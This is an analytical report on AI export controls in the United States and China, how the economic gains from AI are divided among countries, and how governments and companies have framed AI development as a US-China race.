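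The government's best argument may be that distillation makes selling a model's answers close to handing over the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, finds this unconvincing because the rules already cover a similar case. Giving a foreign national object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the chance that someone might laboriously reconstruct a model's abilities from its answers should not make every answer a deemed export.

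Lutnick also cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although his order applied to every country. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers. A week later he lifted the order, which ended the immediate harm.

Weak legal grounds may not matter much if companies comply anyway. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for new models that Trump set up in June. Someone familiar with the June order described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

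### China's controls on its own models

In July Reuters reported that China was considering limits of its own. The Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others over the previous month to discuss restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. Officials also discussed making it a national security offence to steal or leak AI technology. The report relied on three unnamed people, two of whom said the limits might apply only to future models.

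The proposal that followed on 16 October was narrower. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, with six of them banned outright. Companies would need a licence to send the weights or source code of the most powerful models abroad. But foreigners who use a Chinese model through an app, website or other online service would not be affected, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The draft therefore leaves open the online access that the June order closed. An office worker in Lagos could still use a restricted Chinese model through its website, but a Nigerian company that wanted a copy of the weights would normally need Beijing's permission.

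Accounts differ on which models the draft covers. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times describes limits on models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) reads the draft as covering a model for any one of four reasons: it was trained on important data, its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has two trillion parameters, or it meets the test of global leadership. A two-trillion-parameter model trained on ordinary data would therefore be covered on the law firm's reading but not on Bloomberg's.

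Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would exceed the size limit by either account, but Moonshot had already published it. The ministry promises automatic licences for exports of open-source AI, so the next Kimi model could still be released in the same way. But the government would know about each release in advance and could refuse one if it changed the licensing terms.

The rules were still a draft when the consultation closed on 15 November, but one part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before selling any of the listed technologies abroad, licensing them for foreign use or coming under foreign control. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it is still unsettled exactly which activities companies must register.

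The ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gave a more commercial reason, that China used to import technology and now has some worth protecting.

### What other countries concluded

The June order treated America's allies much like its adversaries. Five days later, at the G7 summit in France, Amodei sat next to President Emmanuel Macron and asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. Meanwhile, Anthropic's head of international business told reporters in Seoul that the models would return within days.

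An opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Mint argued that American control was moving from chips to AI itself. The writer found it paradoxical that the United States, which had built its lead partly on foreign talent, was now barring foreign researchers in American laboratories from the models.

Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on AI sovereignty on the day Amodei spoke. They concluded that the episode had strengthened the case for sovereignty, and that people abroad had paid much more attention to the "kill switch" than to the danger of hacking. Many poorer countries worry more about losing jobs and income to foreign AI than about disasters AI might cause.

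Countries that want to be harder to cut off can bargain with critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market or valuable data. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance suggests India could use its data and Brazil its energy. It warns that such leverage may work only once, because the other side will then look for another supplier. Middle powers could also pool their purchases to support a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, an idea behind some of the European Union's efforts. But each member would be tempted to make a separate deal with Washington.

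Governments in the European Union, the Gulf and the Indo-Pacific have announced national computing clusters, domestic models, and legal arrangements to keep data at home or secure access to foreign models. Many of these plans lack clear funding and technical staff. The domestic models are mostly cheap and designed for local languages. They may be good enough for a tax office or a school, but they would not help a bank find out whether a Mythos-class model could break into its systems.

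Foreign companies therefore still depend on American models. Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's largest companies, will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries under a partnership with Anthropic. If Washington imposed the June terms on all Claude models, the company would have to replace Claude across many countries at once. It could switch to an open-weight model, which nobody can turn off, but it would need chips to run it, and many countries need American licences to buy them.

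The United States could reassure such customers by promising secure access in return for safety commitments. The Stanford programme doubts that many governments would trust the promise now. The letter of 26 June illustrates the problem, because even the organisations Lutnick approved could lose Mythos 5 whenever he changed his mind.

### Whether users simply go elsewhere

During the 18 days, Fable's users had good substitutes for most work. The nearest was Opus 4.8, which Anthropic never switched off, and GPT-5.5 was also available, so a customer that left Fable could easily have stayed with an American supplier. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes customers going elsewhere but gives no figures. Most companies cannot change suppliers in 18 days, so any lasting loss of customers would show up later, when contracts come up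 for renewal.

In advanced hacking, by contrast, no rival offered a model as capable as Mythos 5, and even Kimi K3, a month later, was well behind the best American models. Keeping Mythos 5 off the open market therefore probably did deny its abilities to people who could not steal it. Approved defenders also lost access, and for two weeks companies that had been using the model to find holes in their own software had to stop.

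If open-weight models keep trailing by the four to seven months that UK AISI estimates for hacking ability, withholding a model from foreigners gives a government only about half a year to repair its own systems and those of its allies. The June order, however, also took the model away from allies.

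## Where the economic gains and losses from AI fall

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, an architect in Lyon who used it would have lost an assistant, and Anthropic would have lost her subscription. The assistant was probably worth more to her than the subscription was to Anthropic, since she chose to pay for it. Profits, users' gains, job losses and tax revenue cross borders in different ways.

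Developers and chipmakers earn profits for their shareholders, who may live in any country. Users become more productive where they work, though competition may pass that gain on to their customers through lower prices. Some workers lose their jobs, and this can happen even in a country where hardly anyone uses AI, if a foreign company that used to pay them now uses a model instead. Tax revenue depends on where the law treats wages and profits as earned. A government can easily tax a worker who lives in the country, but a foreign developer with no office there may owe it no tax on profits.

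### What one foreign customer keeps

Suppose a software company in Kraków has ten programmers, and each uses an American model once a week to modify existing software. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, estimate that such a task takes 3.54 hours without AI and about 18 minutes with it, a saving of 3.24 hours. Over 46 working weeks, the ten programmers would save about 1,490 hours. If an hour of their work costs the company $40, that time is worth about $59,600. The company would pay the model's developer $12,000 a year, at $100 a month for each programmer.

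| Case | Value of time saved | Paid to the developer | Kept by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated time savings | $59,600 | $12,000 | $47,600 |
| Savings only a fifth as large | $11,900 | $12,000 | −$100 |
| Estimated savings, but a much higher price | $59,600 | $50,000 | $9,600 |

The company keeps 80 per cent of the gain in the first case, but this figure relies on a model's estimate of the time saved, not a measurement. If the estimate is five times too high, the company gains nothing. Its share also depends on the price, which the developer could raise if the company had no other supplier.

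The developer keeps little of the $12,000 as profit. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, $6,600 of the Kraków company's payment would be spent on compute and infrastructure, much of it with American cloud companies. After other costs, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the six months, though it made its first quarterly operating profit between April and June.

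The $47,600 may not stay in Poland either. If the company's clients are German and insist on lower prices, German firms will get part of the gain. If the company dismisses a programmer because the others can do the work, the programmer's lost pay goes to the owner, and Poland's overall gain depends on whether the programmer finds another job.

### Sales at home, users abroad

US customers provided nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's almost $4.6 billion in sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That leaves about $1.6 billion from abroad. But Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025).

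The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Most of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay by usage, mainly businesses, while subscriptions brought in only $789 million. Many foreign consumers probably use Claude for free or on a cheap plan. Both figures come from Anthropic, but it has a strong legal reason to be accurate in a prospectus and a commercial reason to advertise its foreign popularity. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so it does not yet have to publish a comparable split.

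Fan and Nguyen's global estimate suggests that users keep most of the gain. They value the time that AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of the combined GDP of the 86 countries they studied. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), and Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion is about $46 billion a year. Together, the two companies' revenue equals less than 4 per cent of the estimated value, and would equal about 18 per cent if the value were only a fifth as large. Including other developers' revenue would raise these shares.

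The $2.7 trillion is an estimate of the value of the time workers save, not of extra output. Fan and Nguyen cite company surveys in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in which most firms reported no measurable effect on productivity or employment so far. Workers may be spending the saved time on something less useful, or companies may need longer to reorganise. The estimate could also be too large.

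### Where the investment goes

Investment in data centres adds to growth before anyone uses the models they run. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) raised its forecast for US growth that year by 0.3 percentage points to 2.4 per cent, mainly because of spending on AI data centres and chips, according to To Vima's *IMF sees 2026 global growth steady amid AI investment boom*. eWeek's *AI Is Quietly Propping Up the Global Economy, IMF Says* reports that the IMF also found the recent gains were concentrated in a few technology-linked industries.

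In June 2026, an opinion piece in Asia Times put the four largest American cloud companies' planned spending for the year at roughly $650 billion. Alibaba, which the author calls China's most ambitious AI investor, had committed about $53 billion over three years. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the countries because it compares four companies with one. It also doesn't show where the money is spent, and American companies build data centres abroad as well as at home.

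A country that hosts a data centre gets construction work, electricity sales and some tax, but the chips are usually imports. Malaysia's surge in chip imports added to output in Taiwan rather than in Malaysia. American data centres also use Taiwanese chips, so part of the American investment boom raises Taiwan's exports.

Data centre counts don't settle where computing capacity is, because a small centre and a huge one each count as one. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites 5,381 data centres in the United States and about 449 in China. It also cites a Chinese white paper that puts China's share of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" at 39 per cent and the United States' share at 31 per cent. Those shares are hard to reconcile with independent estimates that the United States has many times China's AI compute, though the white paper may include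 far less powerful chips.

### Who uses AI

The widest comparison of AI use across countries comes from Microsoft, which sells AI services. It estimates that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 per cent. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 per cent. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts Singapore next, at 63.4 per cent, followed by Norway, Ireland and France at just under half. The United States, where most of the best models come from, ranked 21st, with 31.3 per cent, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

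Microsoft estimates the share of working-age adults in each country who use generative AI from anonymous data on its own products, adjusted for how many people use other devices or have no internet access. Where it has too little data, it gives the country its region's average. As a result, several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical figures, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes. Coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is also thin. The measure counts people who have used a generative AI product, not how much they use it or whether it helps them.

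In 2025, AI use grew nearly twice as fast in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, as in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*. By the first quarter of 2026, 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the North used AI, compared with 15.4 per cent in the South (Digital Watch, *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows*, 2026).

Anthropic publishes an index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country that scores 1 uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. India was still among the five countries with the most total use because of its large population. The index covers only one company's product and leaves out China.

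Anthropic found that use of Claude per person was 0.7 per cent higher in countries with 1 per cent higher GDP per person, so people in a country twice as rich would use it about 60 per cent more. In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that income did not explain the differences among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. A middle-income government may therefore be able to raise use before the country grows rich, although Strauss's result does not show how.

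### How the gains divide between rich and poor countries

In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) built a model of the world economy for the IMF. In the model, a country's gains from AI depend on how many of its industries AI can affect, how well prepared it is, and whether it has access to the technology and data. They estimate that AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

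Lack of access to models is only one obstacle to gaining from AI. A farmer in Uganda may be free to use the best model in the world, but it cannot harvest a field, whereas a model can write or check the documents that make up much of a London consultant's work.

To test how narrowly the gains are spread within countries, Fan and Nguyen matched conversations with Claude to occupations and measured how concentrated use was in better-paid jobs. A score of 0 means AI use is spread across occupations in line with employment, and a score near 1 means nearly all of it is in the best-paid jobs. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Professionals are fewer than 5 per cent of Tanzania's workers, so nearly everyone else there gains little directly from AI.

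That could change quickly. Concentration fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. It was more likely to fall in countries where English is an official language, perhaps because models are trained mostly on English text and so contain more information about how such countries work. But an unusually large share of Claude's users have been software engineers, so some of the change may come from Anthropic attracting other customers rather than from AI spreading through the economy.

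The study relies on Anthropic's data, although neither researcher works for the company. It leaves out China and the use of Claude through other companies' software. It estimates the value for all AI by scaling up from Claude's market share, and different assumptions about that share give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

### Ding's case for spreading a technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is useful in many industries. Much of the talk of an AI race is based on a view that Ding's theory challenges, that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting its profits.

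In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding supports the theory with three historical cases:

- **Britain in the first Industrial Revolution.** Historians often credit its lead in cotton textiles. Ding gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery through many trades, helped by a large supply of mechanics who could build and adapt it.
- **The United States and Germany before the First World War.** Germany led in chemicals and much of science, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used widely, and to the training of many ordinary mechanical engineers.
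- **Japan and the United States in the late twentieth century.** Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. The United States stayed ahead, in Ding's account, because it spread computers through more of its economy and trained more software engineers.

Ding applied the idea to AI in *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?*, an interview with Klotz from about 2020. He said patents and publications were a worse measure than who could apply innovations faster and more widely. China had won some 900 patents related to facial recognition in 2017 and the United States fewer than 150, but Ding doubted that this lead would do much for other industries. He also called the arms race comparison flawed, because many of AI's benefits are economic and a country can gain them without taking them from its rival.

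Adoption data do not clearly show whether the United States or China is ahead by this standard. In a survey that Qian and Liu cite, 83 per cent of Chinese firms used generative AI regularly, compared with 65 per cent of American ones. But 24 per cent of American firms had built it fully into their processes, compared with 19 per cent of Chinese ones. Qian and Liu also cite a Chinese newspaper's figure of only 15 per cent for adoption among Chinese enterprises, so the results depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they count as use.

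One simulation suggests that China could catch up with the United States or partly overtake it. This is weak evidence because the result depends on inputs the researchers chose. For instance, they assumed that AI would spread in China at the rate the internet did between 2001 and 2011.

The Asia Times piece argues that "America is building AI; China is deploying it", citing factories, vehicles and "AI Plus", a government programme that promotes AI in manufacturing, health care and public services. China also installs about 52 per cent of the world's new industrial robots each year. Many of these robots repeat fixed movements and do not use frontier AI, so the figure is better evidence that Chinese factories adopt machinery quickly than that they use advanced models.

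The United States is well behind the leaders in Microsoft's ranking, which seems to support Ding's warning that the inventor of a technology may not benefit most from it. But having the highest share of users will not make the United Arab Emirates a great power, and two years of data on chatbot use cannot test Ding's theory. The theory is about how far a technology changes production across a large economy, which took decades in his historical cases.

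If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in frontier models matters much less to economic strength than training people to use whatever models are available. Blocking a rival's access to the best model would also do limited economic damage if the rival could use one almost as good. These conclusions would be weaker if AI itself made adoption easier, for example by redesigning a company's processes without the need for many skilled engineers. A country with the best models could then also have an advantage in using them.

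### If a few companies own the replacement for labour

The historical technologies Ding studied mostly needed workers to operate them. AI might instead replace many workers, and their income would then go to the owners of the models, the chips and the businesses that use them.

Suppose a Polish company replaces an accountant who cost it $60,000 a year with an American AI service that costs $10,000, and its output stays the same. The company gains $50,000, the accountant loses $60,000, and $10,000 leaves Poland. If the accountant finds another job paying more than $10,000, Poland comes out ahead, although the accountant may be much worse off. If the AI service cost $55,000, the accountant's new job would have to pay more than that for Poland to gain.

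The price of an AI model depends on competition. A developer with the only model good enough to replace accountants could charge nearly as much as an accountant costs, and much of the world's pay for that work would go to the developer's owners. If several companies sold such models, or anyone could download one, the price would fall towards the cost of running it. The spread of models across borders, which governments try to stop for security reasons, therefore helps to keep income from concentrating in this way.

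So far, competition seems to limit what developers can charge. OpenAI's revenue stayed roughly flat for two months in the autumn of 2026, nearly 20 per cent below the company's forecast, after its GPT-6.2 model disappointed some users. Cheaper Chinese models attract American customers too. Airbnb's chief executive has said the company relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, so in that case an American company and its customers gain from a Chinese model.

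There are also signs that the gains are concentrated. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much in the year to September 2026 as they had a year earlier. Five customers provided roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). Amazon and Google are among its largest shareholders, sell it computing power and resell its models. In 2025 they kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales made through them. They can therefore earn from AI in several ways even if competition eliminates developers' profits.

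None of this shows that income is moving from workers to the owners of AI on a large scale. Anthropic's revenue could grow ninefold because customers found new uses for Claude without laying anyone off. To test this, researchers would need to compare wages and profits at the companies that use AI most with those at similar companies that use it less, across several countries.

### Jobs that disappear in another country

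The clearest way AI can cause losses abroad is by replacing outsourced work. If an American insurer replaces a call centre in Manila with an American developer's model, the insurer saves money and the developer earns a fee, while the Philippines loses the wages and the spending they supported.

Fan and Nguyen estimate that answering a customer's questions takes 21 minutes without AI and a little over three with it. In practice the effect may be much smaller. They cite a study of a customer-service centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 per cent on average, with the biggest gains among the least experienced staff. At that rate, 87 people could do the work of 100. A centre that passed the savings on to its clients might win enough extra business to keep all 100, but a client that switched fully to AI would need none of them.

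Large outsourcing companies are trying to become AI suppliers. Tata Consultancy Services' plan to give Claude to 50,000 employees could help it do more work for each client. But its clients may object to paying for as many people as before, or may buy Claude directly.

Usage data cannot show these losses, because Anthropic records where the insurer's staff use Claude but not which foreign contractor lost the work. Trade statistics might show a fall in the Philippines' exports of business services, but not whether AI caused it. Fan and Nguyen do not estimate job losses, though they cite other research in which AI reduced employment in some occupations even as wages rose.

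### What governments could tax or own

A government usually has more to tax in its own economy than in a foreign developer's fees. In the Kraków example, a tax of 20 per cent on the company's extra profit of $47,600 would raise about $9,500. Some European governments tax large internet companies' local revenue, and a similar tax of 3 per cent on the developer's $12,000 fee would raise $360. A higher rate would raise more, but the developer might add the tax to its price.

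Replacing workers can reduce tax revenue even when it makes the country richer. If the Polish accountant and her employer paid $18,000 in income tax and social contributions, and the company paid 20 per cent tax on its extra profit of $50,000, the government would collect $10,000 instead of $18,000 until she found another job. It would also have to support her in the meantime. This would most affect governments that rely heavily on taxing wages.

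The United States does not automatically collect the tax that other countries lose when they buy American AI. Anthropic made an operating loss of about $8 billion in 2025, and loss-making companies usually owe little tax on profits. American governments do tax its employees' pay and shareholders' gains when they sell. A developer's accounts can show its total tax bill, but trade statistics generally group AI subscriptions with other computer services, so they cannot show how much each country pays for foreign AI or how much tax it loses.

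Foreign investors can own part of the AI industry. Anthropic offered its shares to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and parts of Europe as well as the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A foreign pension fund or state investment fund that buys them would gain if Anthropic came to earn a large share of the world's income, but could lose heavily if competition kept prices low.

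Owning shares in Anthropic would not give a foreign government much control over it. Its seven founders together direct 50.1 per cent of the votes on important company matters, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the company considers concentrated control necessary to reduce AI's risks. Even a much larger foreign shareholding could not have kept Fable 5 available in June 2026, because the order came from the US government.

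## What official plans, lobbying and surveys say about a race

In November 2017, four months after China published its plan to lead the world in AI, two Cambridge researchers warned that both an AI race and the growing talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*). They acknowledged that companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and that China had just announced its ambitions. But they thought people could describe the rush to develop AI in ways that made cooperation easier.

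A government's plan may be evidence of what it wants, and may also change what its rival wants. Plans and speeches can help show whether the United States and China want the same thing, whether only one of them can have it, and whether each is speeding up because of the other. A government might want AGI or superintelligence, wide use of AI in its economy, or a supply of chips that no foreign power can cut off. Two countries can both have wide use of AI and their own chips. AGI would leave a clear loser only if it gave its first owner lasting dominance.

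### What Washington wants to win

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance", as New Digital Age reports. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes this as a contest with one finish line and one victor. The plan's comparison with the space race supports that reading, but its stated prize does not, because the country with the largest ecosystem may lose its lead within five years and the country with the second largest still benefits from having it.

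AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military from economic victory, and compares economic victory to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. Most of the plan's measures fit economic victory. The administration wants to remove regulation, speed up data centre construction, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially for the Defense Department. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

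After OpenAI released ChatGPT, some officials in the Biden administration came to fear that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a January 2025 Axios report that these officials were "unusually blunt" in private about wanting to keep China from getting there first. This is a good sign that their concern was sincere, although officials also brief journalists in private to shape a story.

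Trump's advisers have been more sceptical. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven ...". The main American goal therefore moved from reaching AGI first to selling American technology worldwide, though politicians kept calling both a race. The administration later switched to the term "super intelligence", but only the name changed, so this does not prove that the goal moved back.

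The clearest official call for a race to AGI is still the congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project, but the US government has not consistently acted on it. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government determined to win would be unlikely to loosen its chip controls repeatedly, as Washington has, including by letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

American politicians do cite China as the reason for moving fast. In January 2025 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated a description of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957 (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually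 Assured Deregulation* argues that such language has led politicians to sacrifice domestic regulation.

The argument returned in September 2026, when Amodei called for pacing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. If China were his only reason, he should accept a pause once China agreed to one. But he also said AI companies could regulate themselves, which would be a reason to oppose a moratorium regardless of China's actions. His statement therefore doesn't show whether he would support slowing down if China did.

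### What Beijing wants from AI

China's 2017 plan also aimed at first place, since its goal was to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation, which only one country can be. American defence circles noticed immediately. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

Later Chinese documents put more weight on using AI. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in AI Plus, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy. Its most urgent priorities are economic growth and China's demographic problems. In the state newspaper People's Daily, the country's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If China sees AI this way, it has little reason to mind other countries having it too.

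China's five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (AGI). Transformer considers this wording too cautious to commit China to any approach. The Chinese term for AGI also means something closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the same phrase can suggest a bid for superhuman AI to an American reader and a versatile tool to a Chinese one.

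Chip independence has a firmer place in Chinese policy. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke describe a 2024 resolution, drafted by Xi Jinping and other members of the Politburo, on how China will meet its economic goals and overcome technological chokepoints, the places where a foreign government could cut off supply. The most obvious chokepoint in AI is chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts, so the resolution is good evidence that China reacts to what the United States does. But China would probably react to losing a supplier even if it had no interest in reaching AGI first.

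At the World AI Conference in 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for the global governance of AI and called for "global solidarity" and common technical standards. Governments write such plans partly to impress foreigners, so this one is weak evidence of China's private intentions. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) describes a more competitive Chinese policy abroad, a "Digital Silk Road" that embeds Chinese platforms and standards in developing economies.

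The clearest overlap between the American and Chinese governments' goals is that each wants other countries to build on its technology and adopt its standards. If a ministry in Nairobi builds its services on Chinese models, American companies lose a customer, though not necessarily for good, because the ministry can change supplier later.

| Document or statement | Main goal | Can both countries have it? |
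|---|---|---|
| China's plan, 2017 | To be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 | No |
| US congressional commission, 2024 | To reach AGI first | No |
| Chinese resolution, 2024 | Economic development without foreign chokepoints | Yes |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | The largest AI ecosystem and American standards worldwide | Only in part |
| AI Plus | Use of AI across the economy | Yes |
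| China's global governance plan, 2025 | Cooperation and common standards | Yes, unless the standards favour one side |
| Chinese five-year plan, 2026 | Exploring paths to general AI, among many other goals | Depends on what general AI can do |

### The claim that Americans invented the race to superintelligence

Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two researchers who issued the 2018 warning, went further in a 2026 chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote. He says that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Loke accept that rivalry between the two countries is inevitable for now, and deny only that China is trying to reach AGI before the United States does.

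They say that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and regard today's methods as promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state project on that scale would need.

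The point about compute is the strongest, because a government would struggle to hide a project that uses hundreds of thousands of chips, even if it left the goal out of its published plans. Outside analysts already track Chinese companies' data centres as far away as Johor. Although no such project exists today, Beijing might still be able to order Alibaba, ByteDance and others to pool their chips later.

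Chinese scientists also disagree about what AGI would require. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that bigger language models will achieve it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI would have to interact with the physical world. If the government agreed, it would have good reason to fund robots rather than ever larger training runs. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, sees no "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI in most Chinese discussion of it.

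Several other writers on China agree that Washington has misread the contest. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces American policy to the ideas that controlling compute would make AI safer and that the United States should exploit its control of "choke point" technologies. Researchers first applied the idea about compute to misuse in general, and then to China in particular. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, finds two distinct contests with different rules and stakes.

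These sources are not fully independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 warning, the essay in The Wire China and the main research on lobbying, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for much of their case. Triolo and Graylin have also written together. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who read the Chinese documents without knowing one another's conclusions.

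### How companies used China in their lobbying

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, including Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, traced how technology companies and their allies used the China argument to lobby from 2017 onwards, in advertisements, essays, congressional hearings and submissions to the government. Transformer's account of the work, written by one of the co-authors, also describes what the companies wanted at the time, which contracts they won and which officials had worked for them.

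The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

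Military suppliers had more direct reasons to describe AI as a race. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

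Later campaigns targeted regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. It gave competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for the government and relax copyright limits on training data, though OpenAI would benefit from looser copyright law whether or not China were racing.

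Spending on AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), though this covers all AI lobbying, not only lobbying that mentioned China. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz started Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), which raised more than $100 million. Wired reported in May 2026 that a related non-profit, Build American AI, was running an influence campaign that promoted AI and encouraged fear of China. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) eagerly repeated this to foreign readers, since Chinese state media have an interest in portraying American fears as manufactured.

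Lobbyists gave conflicting accounts of China's approach to regulating AI. Some told politicians that China had little intention of regulating it, so American rules would give China the lead. But in the Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, the head of the start-up DeepMedia AI warned against copying China's heavy, state-driven regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) calls the wider pattern in those hearings "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies promote the country's culture, values and interests.

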